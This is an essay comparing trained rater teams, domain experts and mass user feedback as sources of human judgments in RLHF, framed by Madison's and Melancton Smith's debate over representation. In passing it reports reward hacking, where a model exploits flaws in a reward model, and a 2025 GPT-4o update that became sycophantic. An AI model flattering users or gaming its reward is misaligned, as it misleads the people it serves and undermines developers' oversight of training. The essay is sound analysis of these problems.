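# Expert Raters or Mass User Feedback in AI Training: Madison's Case for Representatives Applied

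## Madison's argument for representatives and the three kinds of AI rater

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human opinion. A person picks the better of two answers to the same question, or taps a thumbs-up under an answer in the live product, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of answer people preferred. Anyone whose judgment is used this way is a rater, paid or not. A developer can recruit and instruct a small team, ask members of a profession such as medicine, or collect its users' reactions, and the choice affects how the model behaves.

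Americans faced a similar choice in 1787 and 1788, when they debated whether to ratify the proposed federal Constitution. They disagreed, among other things, over whether a legislature should improve on public opinion or reproduce it. James Madison, one of the Constitution's framers, argued for improving on it in a newspaper essay now known as Federalist No. 10. His argument applies only partly to AI, since companies appoint raters and nobody elects them. But he and his opponents both thought hard about how a chosen body can go wrong.

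### Madison's remedy for faction

Madison worried about faction. In *The Federalist 10*, he defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, "united and actuated by some common impulse of passion, or of interest" that runs against other people's rights or the lasting interests of the whole community.

Madison rejected both ways of removing the causes of faction. He thought abolishing liberty would be worse than faction itself, and giving every citizen the same opinions and interests was impossible while people reason imperfectly and own different amounts and kinds of property. He also doubted that wise rulers would reliably settle the quarrels, because "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm." A constitution can therefore only control the effects of faction. The majority can vote down a minority faction, but a majority faction can sacrifice everyone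 else through properly conducted votes. Madison saw nothing to check it in a direct democracy, where citizens assemble and govern in person.

His remedy was elected representation across a large territory. Election would "refine and enlarge the public views" by passing them through a chosen body, whose members might see the country's true interest better than the public would and be less likely to sacrifice it for a passing advantage. This part of the argument is called refinement, or the filter. Separately, a large territory takes in so many different interests that a majority with a common motive to oppress is less likely to form, and if one does form, its members have trouble discovering their own strength and acting together. Madison wrote that this effect of size was "principally" what made factions less dangerous in a republic, so an argument that borrows only the filter leaves out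 the part he relied on more.

Madison wrote only that it "may well happen" that representatives judge better than the people would, and he warned that representation could also have the opposite effect. Men "of factious tempers, of local prejudices, or of sinister designs" might win office by intrigue or corruption and then betray the people who chose them. He also thought the representative body had to be large enough to guard against "the cabals of a few" and small enough to avoid "the confusion of a multitude".

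### The mirror

By contrast, the Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution, wanted legislators to be similar to their constituents. Melancton Smith told New York's ratifying convention on 21 June 1788 that representatives should "resemble those they represent" and be "a true picture of the people", in a speech reproduced in Teaching American History's *Elliot's Debates*. He argued this largely because of what legislators need to know. To set a tax well, they have to know how the burden will fall on different classes, and Smith thought people of middling means understood that better than the rich did. He expected a small house elected from large districts to fill up with what he called the natural aristocracy, whose members scarcely noticed taxes. He still wanted them in the house, but with enough ordinary people beside them to keep them in check. Fishkin (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy*,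 calls Madison's position the filter and the Anti-Federalist position the mirror.

Smith also objected that the small chosen body was the easiest part of the system to corrupt. The two houses of the proposed Congress would have 91 members, and 46 made a quorum, so whoever secured 24 votes could carry any point. He and Madison were closer on numbers than this suggests, since Smith also thought a thousand members too many to deliberate. They disagreed about whether good judgment about people's interests comes from standing at some distance from them or from sharing their circumstances. Almost the same question arises with AI raters.

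### How human judgments train a model

The main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a language model that has already learned to produce fluent text from a huge body of writing. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the rest into four steps:

1. Raters rank several of the model's answers by some criterion, such as helpfulness or harm.
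2. Where several raters have judged the same answers, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority vote.
3. The developer uses the results to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts the score that any answer would get.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

People cannot read every answer that training generates, so developers use a reward model to rate answers in their place, millions of times if necessary. The reward model is imperfect, so developers usually penalize the language model for drifting too far from its starting point. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without this penalty, the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

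Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Turned round, the formula gives the gap that a set of judgments implies. If a share p of raters prefer A, then

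r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

When 70% of raters prefer A, the learned gap between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At 90% it is about 2.2, and at an even split it is zero. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, because only the gaps matter. The gap depends only on the share of raters who prefer A, so 70% who barely prefer it produce the same gap as 70% who care a great deal.

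The fourth step can turn a modest lead into near-unanimity. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the result for an idealised case. Training multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the starting model produces two answers equally often, and raters split 70 to 30 between them. With β at 1, the trained model produces the answers in the ratio 70 to 30, matching the raters' split. With β at 5, the ratio is (0.7/0.3)^5, or about 69 to 1, so the minority's answer nearly disappears.

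With three or more answers, Bradley-Terry training works as a voting system. Halpern and colleagues show that, given unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to score each answer separately, it ranks answers by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 55% of raters prefer A to B, raters split evenly between A and a third answer C, and 90% prefer B to C. A beats B directly, but B gets the higher Borda score because it averages 67.5% against its two rivals, while A averages 52.5%. Many developers reduce each comparison to its majority winner before training, which ranks answers by contests won instead. The same raters would then put A first. The Borda count protects somewhat against a narrow majority because it favours answers that few people object to, but it doesn't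 protect against a mistake that most raters share.

The reward model learns the preferences of the people who supplied its data, and nothing in this arithmetic corrects them. Experimental evidence suggests that the choice of raters matters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to gender-related prompts. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's and on men's ratings ended up 3.4 percentage points apart on toxicity. On emotional awareness, the gap was 5.0 points between models trained on liberal and conservative raters and 4.7 between those trained on white and Black raters.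 These differences are modest, and people within each group disagreed a good deal. The team also trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, so the result is better evidence about the choice of raters than about reward models.

The pool of raters shapes a reward model, but some of the model's leanings come from the language model it is built on, before raters give any feedback. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes reward models built on different language models, with the source and quantity of preference data held constant. Differences in values that came from the underlying models persisted.

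### Three pools of raters

A trained team is a small group of paid raters whom the developer screens and instructs. The classic example is the team that rated answers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report hiring about 40 contractors after testing how well they spotted harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. Coyne notes that candidates' agreement with the researchers' own rankings also counted. The contractors followed detailed written instructions and took hard cases to a shared chat room, where the researchers answered their questions. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 paired comparisons per prompt.

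Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model followed the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves. They also conceded that a contractor who reads only the prompt may misjudge what its writer wanted, which is close to Smith's complaint. Coyne calls the raters' role here extension, because they extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. Paid rating is still in use. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to crowd workers, without stating how many workers there are or how it instructs them.

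Domain experts are raters whom a developer picks for their professional knowledge. For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 111 physicians from a range of specialties to judge 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions. Three physicians labelled each pair independently, and the majority decided the label. An AI model then drafted a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer to that question should contain. One physician corrected the draft and another audited the corrections, for up to three rounds. So besides a verdict, the record contains reasons, which rankings and clicks lack.

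The answer pairs came with preference labels from ordinary users. Individual physicians matched those labels only 60 to 64% of the time, while random guessing would match about 50%. The physicians do seem to see something that lay users miss, but this is easy to overstate because they also often disagreed with each other. All three agreed on just 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average.

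Mass user feedback consists of the thumbs, emoji and similar signals that people leave while using a product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on one such signal, the heart or "Love" reaction in its Meta AI chatbot. These raters select themselves and receive no instructions. They react by pressing and holding on a message, which they do for about one message in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly. Each answer is recorded as a yes or a no, and an answer without a heart counts as a no. Because there is no pair of answers to compare, Meta did not use Bradley-Terry here and instead trained a classifier to estimate the probability that an answer would earn a heart. The classifier still reflects its pool of raters, in this case the minority of users who give hearts and the moments at which they do so.

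Developers can also combine feedback from different pools of raters. Meta gave the heart score a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, both scored by paid annotators. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) likewise describes rewards from many sources, whose relative weights shape how the model turns out. The developer sets those weights, so a few people decide how much even mass user feedback affects the model.

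### Popular distortion and capture

Feedback from any of these pools can go wrong in two ways. One is popular distortion, an error or short-term liking that many raters share without coordinating. Alexander Hamilton, Madison's co-author, described something similar in Federalist No. 71, where he warned against yielding to "every sudden breeze of passion", a line that Fishkin quotes. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to its GPT-4o model whose training included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, and the company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI blamed several changes acting together and did not describe any organised campaign by users. It thought the ratings had probably made things worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

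Adding more raters does not fix this, because independent errors cancel out as the numbers grow but a shared bias remains. If 70% of users prefer the flattering answer, more clicks only bring the learned reward gap closer to 0.85. Paid raters are also vulnerable to shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how rating conditions can push many judgments the same way even when each rater works alone, and how the reward model can then learn that shift.

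Capture is control of the feedback by an organised group, or by whoever selects and instructs the raters. Madison's cabals and Smith's 24 votes are both examples. The remedies for the two failures can conflict. A developer can tell a team of forty to mark down flattery, and the team may then resist a liking for it that millions of users share. But written instructions would work just as well for a developer who wanted the model to favour its own products. Ordinary users have no instructor, so nobody could order them to do this, but nobody tells them to mark down flattery either.

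## The case for a small trained team

The case for a small trained team is that the developer can control how the team rates. Raters who share one written standard should reward the same behaviour, so their ratings train the model consistently. The developer can test raters before hiring them, correct their mistakes and drop the careless ones. It also remains answerable for the result, because it wrote the standard and can't blame a bad model on users' preferences.

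Vague instructions can do worse than add random error. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the technique, warns that they can bias the feedback systematically, and the model then learns the bias. Random error also does harm, by shrinking the gap between the scores the reward model learns to give good and bad answers. Suppose the standard clearly favours answer A over answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters who apply it correctly 95% of the time teach the reward model a gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Raters who get it right 75% of the time teach it a gap of only 1.1, so it scores a clear difference in quality as if it were a matter of taste.

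### OpenAI's contractors

Ouyang and colleagues used four tests to choose the InstructGPT contractors in 2022. Candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political passages, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers compared these flags and rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team that covered many groups but could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

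The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels on the first two tests and a grade of 6 on the third. They treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice by judgment.

Once at work, the contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. That is a respectable rate, since researchers in an earlier project on summarising text, a narrower task, agreed about 73% of the time. If every comparison has one right answer and each rater finds it with probability q, independently of the others, then two raters are both right or both wrong with probability q² + (1 − q)². For this to equal 0.726, q must be about 0.84.

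But the same formula gives 0.726 if nobody makes mistakes and, on each comparison, 84% of raters prefer one answer while 16% prefer the other. An agreement rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether raters were careless or had different preferences.

The tests also may not have made the contractors more consistent. A second group, which OpenAI hired through the same firms but did not screen, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened team did. This wasn't a controlled trial, but it is some evidence against the view that screening produces consistent labels. OpenAI also did little to correct inconsistent labels afterwards. To save money, it had only one contractor label most comparisons, so other contractors could not outvote a careless one.

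Ouyang and colleagues surveyed the team anonymously, and 19 people, fewer than half, replied. About three quarters of them were under 35, and none was 65 or older. Half were men, and 17 of the 19 had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups at 22% each, ahead of Americans at 17%. With so few replies, one person changes these percentages by about five points, but the contractors still differed from OpenAI's own staff.

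The contractors, however, applied rules that OpenAI's staff wrote. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and so by proxy to OpenAI's. They also said they were not claiming that they themselves, the contractors or OpenAI's customers were the right source of preferences.

The instructions gave the researchers a great deal of control. They told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Instructions could also have unwanted effects. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length in reply to simple questions, and the researchers suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what the model knew. They could at least identify a likely cause and rewrite the instruction.

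### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic was much less strict in the same year. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring crowdworkers, people who take on small paid tasks online. The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful, but mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They spot-checked the workers' writing, expecting that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well, and didn't remove anyone for giving labels that others disagreed with. The researchers hoped that a varied dataset and the wisdom of the crowd would work as well as a smaller dataset with more checking.

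Most of this crowd's judgments came from a group half the size of OpenAI's team. When Anthropic chose its regular workers, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data.

Bai and colleagues later labelled about 320 comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers around 63% of the time (guessing would give 50%). They called this poor compared with similar projects, though they suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. The 63% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 72.6%, which measures agreement among the contractors. The crowdworkers also made some basic mistakes, such as often preferring answers with broken web links. A line of instructions and a few spot checks of the labels might have prevented this.

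Yet Anthropic's method worked better than the 63% suggests. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model picked the better answer 86% of the time, compared with a reported average of 75% for people. On the 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A reward model learns from tens of thousands of judgments, so random errors by individual workers matter less. This weakens the argument for screening out everyone who disagrees, but not the argument for written instructions, which can correct a shared habit such as trusting links without opening them.

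### AI raters with a written standard

People no longer have to do all of this judging. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a long document that describes how they should behave and why. According to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude itself uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses like those OpenAI paid contractors to make. Anthropic calls the constitution the "final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave, and any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. That would include Anthropic's instructions to human raters.

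OpenAI also trains its models towards a written document, the *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out principles for their behaviour. OpenAI describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, and acknowledges that the models in its products do not yet fully reflect the document's principles. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present a set of tests of how well models follow it.

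Anthropic doesn't state what share of its rankings now comes from Claude. People, including Anthropic's crowd workers, still do some of the rating. People also write the constitution that sets the standard, and Anthropic consulted outside experts and earlier versions of Claude on it. The human role has moved partly from rating answers to deciding what Claude should look for when it rates them.

AI raters extend several advantages of a small team. They can apply a long document to far more answers than forty people could read, and a developer that changes a rule can have them judge all the old answers again. A published standard also makes the developer easier to hold to account. Anthropic argues that its constitution lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours the company intended. A critic can then object to the rule itself instead of guessing what the raters had in mind.

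An AI rater's mistakes, however, are less independent than those of a human team. Forty contractors will misread an ambiguous rule in different ways, while one AI model may misread it the same way every time. The model also brings biases from its earlier training, much as reward models do. If few people write the standard and no team of raters interprets it, fewer people shape the result than in 2022.

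### What screening removes

The main objection to a trained team is that screening decides the result. If a developer hires raters because they agree with it, their later agreement proves very little. This is a problem when the developer presents the ratings as evidence of what people in general want, but not when the raters' only job is to apply the designers' judgment. In that case, as Coyne notes, designers may check the raters' labels against their own and overrule them.

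Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, show that the choice of raters can change verdicts. Their main evidence comes from the data in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy. They measured each rater's inconsistency by how widely the person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random sets of that person's ratings, and split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. Then they repeatedly drew five raters, from everyone or from one half only, and took a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50.

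They report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests and moved mean ratings by over 13 points. Their detailed results support smaller numbers. Counting only the more consistent half's votes flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or about 11%. Counting only the less consistent half's votes flipped another 11, and the 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings, so dropping one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

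Li and colleagues had also picked mostly borderline requests, where a small shift can change the majority verdict. A filter that changes one verdict in nine on such requests still matters, because that is where developers most need guidance. Li and colleagues did not test OpenAI's kind of screening, which measured candidates' agreement with the researchers rather than with themselves, or train a model on the filtered ratings.

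The filter may have removed people's real opinions as well as noise, but some of the noise is certainly real. Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies and occasionally scored the same reply more than once. One person gave the same response to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 repeats with scores at least 15 points apart and judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real preference to express. They chose these cases because they were inconsistent, so the count doesn't show how common the problem is. In the harm data, they compared pairs of requests that differed only in wording. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

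However, the filter behind the 18.6% used the spread of each person's ratings within a theme, not repeated questions, and a rater can have good reasons for a wide spread. One rater might score every request about self-harm near 90, while another gives 20 to a question about prevention and 95 to a request for a method. The second rater counts as less consistent and looks more lenient on average, despite making no mistakes. Comparing each person's spread with random sets of their own ratings doesn't solve this, because it still favours people who judge by topic over people who judge by the details of the request.

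The less consistent raters were also more permissive, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. Age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter probably didn't exclude a particular demographic group. But it did remove much of the lenient opinion about harm, and Li and colleagues had built their dataset to preserve such disagreements. The filter therefore removed some noise and some real opinions, and the published results can't separate the two.

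Defenders of trained teams can reasonably reply that if screening had produced a model that only screened raters liked, other raters should have liked it less. In OpenAI's test, unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened contractors did. OpenAI also divided the screened contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of the excluded group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. This is good evidence on ordinary requests, such as writing and brainstorming, where most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. It is weaker evidence on contested questions, and the unscreened raters came from the same two hiring platforms as the screened contractors.

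A developer can also screen raters in a way that is fairer to dissenters, by checking whether they score identical items consistently instead of whether they agree with the researchers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. On a task that costs $5,000, repeating 5% would add $250. This check would screen out people who score at random without excluding those who hold steady but unusual opinions. Someone who consistently misunderstands the instructions would also pass, so the developer still has to ask raters what they took a word like "helpful" to mean. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes shifts in raters' judgment during the work, which a test at hiring would miss but repeats across several sessions can catch.

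The developer then has to decide what to do with the disagreement that remains. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for keeping each rater's labels separate, because merged labels reward a model as much for being decisive when raters split as when they agreed. Separate labels may not be enough to make a model learn unpopular views. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines algorithms that predict each rater's judgments. They did best for raters who agreed with the others, and having more ratings from a person made no significant difference. The paper advises dataset creators who want better predictions to refine their guidelines so that raters agree more. That makes sense where raters misread the task, but where they understand it and still disagree, tighter guidelines would only teach them to give the developer's answer.

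## The case for domain experts

A tighter guideline helps only if whoever writes it knows the right answer. A developer's staff often don't know the safe dose of a drug, the deadline for a legal appeal or the signs that someone may attempt suicide, and neither do most of their raters and users. The case for domain experts is that they notice when an answer on these subjects is wrong, while other raters reward it for being clear and kind.

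### Approval without knowledge

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested how well lay people notice medical errors. They took 150 questions patients had asked doctors on a health website, generated new answers with GPT-3, an early language model, and asked four physicians to judge the accuracy of each new answer. In one experiment, 96 lay people then rated a mixture of AI and doctors' answers without knowing who wrote them. They rated 87% of the inaccurate AI answers as valid, compared with 95% of the accurate AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers.

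Lay approval rose with accuracy, but only by eight points, which is a weak signal to train on. However, the experiment counted an AI answer as inaccurate if most of the physicians had at least some doubt about it, so not all of these answers were plainly wrong. The lay raters also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which may explain part of those answers' low score.

*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's. The researchers note that lawyers tend to hedge and give both sides of an argument. The result is evidence only about what lay people like, since the experiment didn't establish whose advice was better.

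But lay people and professionals sometimes agree. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, showed 150 lay people and 23 licensed therapists pairs of answers to real mental health questions, one by a therapist and one by a chatbot. Both groups rated the chatbots' answers higher on clarity, support and respect, and the therapists also rated them as more professionally acceptable. But the researchers had already screened all the answers for harm, so the therapists had few dangerous errors to catch. A developer that only wants to know whether an answer is clear and supportive may gain little by paying a professional.

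### How experts enter training and testing

Experts can write the grading criteria as well as rate answers. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries to create HealthBench, a test of medical answers released in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with each criterion worth between −10 and +10 points. An AI model, GPT-4.1, checks answers against the criteria, so physicians don't have to read every answer from every new model.

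Physicians also graded a sample of answers, which let OpenAI check GPT-4.1's marking. By OpenAI's account, the physicians agreed with each other 55 to 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Each judgment was a yes or no on whether an answer met one criterion, and nearly every case had two graders. The graders split on 22.5% of cases. Chance would produce much of the agreement on the other 77.5%, because physicians said yes 77% of the time, and two physicians who said yes at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²).

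Graders disagreed more often when a conversation lacked information, but not when medicine had no settled answer to the question. They disagreed 28.0% of the time on conversations that other physicians had marked as ambiguous or short of context, compared with 13.4% on those with unsettled medical questions and 13.2% on those with no uncertainty. Developers could therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by giving raters fuller cases, although these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

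The criteria physicians write seem mostly sound. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench, has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries (*InclusionMed*, 2026). *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) reports a check of the benchmark's 985 clinical criteria against medical guidelines, which supported 881 (89%), contradicted 28, and did not address or settle the rest. An AI model did most of the checking, and the researchers allow for errors of up to 3%.

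But guidelines don't determine how much each criterion should count. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians set the weights without giving reasons. Guidelines also differ between countries, and *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese medical test, notes that HealthBench doesn't cover Chinese guidelines.

Expert corrections can also improve training. Lyu and colleagues had physicians correct AI-drafted checklists, then trained one model on the drafts and another on the corrected versions. The model trained on the drafts scored 46.9 on HealthBench, and the one trained on the corrected versions scored 51.0. Physicians also wrote HealthBench's criteria, so part of the gain may come from shared professional taste rather than better medical answers.

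OpenAI relied on experts even more heavily for conversations about mental health. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Ordinary feedback would include few ratings of these conversations, and someone in distress might well approve of a harmful answer.

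More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians, helped update GPT-5. Some wrote ideal answers, some analysed or rated the models' answers, and others advised on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists then compared more than 1,800 answers from the updated GPT-5 and earlier models. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, they judged 52% fewer of the updated model's answers undesirable than GPT-4o's. The reduction was 42% for emotional reliance on the chatbot and 39% for psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms. The experts agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time.

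These figures don't isolate the clinicians' contribution, because OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without their help. The company also made the final decisions. It defined the possible harms before asking outside experts to review its definitions, and earlier that year it had released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite the doubts of some expert testers.

### What a majority vote can do

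The experts in these projects often disagreed, so a developer has to combine their judgments. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is likely to be right. His jury theorem makes these assumptions:

- The group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one option is correct.
- Each member picks the correct option with the same probability, p.
- Members make their errors independently of each other.

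If p, each person's chance of being right, is above one half, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. When p is below one half, adding people makes the group more likely to be wrong, so it would be better to ask one person.

If three independent experts are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). If 1,001 independent lay raters are each right only 55% of the time, their majority is right about 99.9% of the time, but if each is right 45% of the time, that falls to about 0.1%. Condorcet's jury theorem therefore supports experts only where lay people are more often wrong than right, or where their errors aren't independent.

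Independence is usually the less plausible assumption. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), two theorists of collective decision-making, call it "notoriously violated". Suppose lay raters are right 60% of the time on four fifths of questions, and a common misconception lowers that to 35% on the rest, for an average of 55%. A crowd of 1,001 will get almost all of the ordinary questions right but almost all of the misleading ones wrong. Its majority will therefore be right about 80% of the time, compared with 99.9% if the raters' errors were independent and 97.2% for the three experts.

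Experts share misconceptions too, since they learn from the same textbooks and colleagues. Three experts who always made the same mistakes would be no better than one. Each expert may also be right less than 90% of the time. If OpenAI's clinicians were judging questions with one right answer and erred independently, their 71 to 77% agreement would mean each was right about 82 to 87% of the time, and a majority of three would be right 92 to 95% of the time.

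The theorem also requires a correct answer to exist, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call its main metaphysical assumption. Experts often judge questions that have no correct answer. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, had 73 software experts choose between pairs of working programs that differed in style. In one example, two of three experts preferred the version with few explanatory comments, and the third strongly preferred the version with many. Adding experts would show which style is more popular, but the majority would have no error to correct.

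### Diversity against ability

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a large group that resembles the population can judge better than a small group of the most capable people, because its members think about problems in more varied ways. She draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best individual solvers, who tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place.

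Landemore also uses Page's identity for numerical estimates, in which the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 500 mg. Three pharmacists guess 450, 460 and 470, while three lay people guess 200, 500 and 830. The lay people's individual errors are typically much larger, but their average guess of 510 is closer to the right dose than the pharmacists' 460, because the lay people's errors fall on both sides of it.

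Critics reply that the conditions are too demanding. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. One assumption is that everyone can recognise a better answer when someone proposes it. Shekar and colleagues' lay raters mostly couldn't do this with medical advice, and AI raters usually work alone, so nobody shows them what they missed. Page's identity doesn't help with a shared error either. If all three lay people had guessed around 1,000 mg, their average would also have been around 1,000 mg.

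Landemore's argument is stronger where lay people have knowledge that experts lack. A patient may know better than a doctor whether an instruction is practical at home, much as Melancton Smith thought ordinary taxpayers understood the burden of a tax. Her argument also supports choosing experts who think differently from one another, because like-minded specialists will share blind spots.

### Three psychiatrists, three standards

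Choosing varied experts makes agreement harder, as one study of mental health advice illustrates. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or addiction. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote 90 responses each, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written which. They scored every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, giving 8,640 scores in all. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice cases.

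The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses themselves:

ICC = V(responses) / (V(responses) + V(raters) + V(remainder))

V(raters) is the variation from some raters being stricter overall than others. V(remainder) is the remaining variation, including disagreements about particular responses. At an ICC of 1, all raters give each response the same score. Near 0, a score gives almost no information about the response. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent.

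| Factor | ICC for one psychiatrist | ICC for the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

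A single psychiatrist's scores were unreliable on every factor, and least reliable on boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its limits and advised people to seek professional help.

Disagreement was also greater on dangerous subjects. The psychiatrists' scores deviated by an average of 0.598 points on responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on self-harm, compared with 0.461 on ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the worst categories, though the deviation for hallucinations was marginally higher, at 0.602. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

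Afterwards the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three coherent outlooks:

- Expert A put safety first and asked of each response, "could this hurt someone?" Responses that avoided harm generally passed, even if they did little good. A's average score was 4.19.
- Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. A safe response could still fail if it was so cold that the person closed the chat. B's average was 3.76.
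- Expert C stressed cultural context and wanted chatbots to state their limits explicitly. C's average was 3.64.

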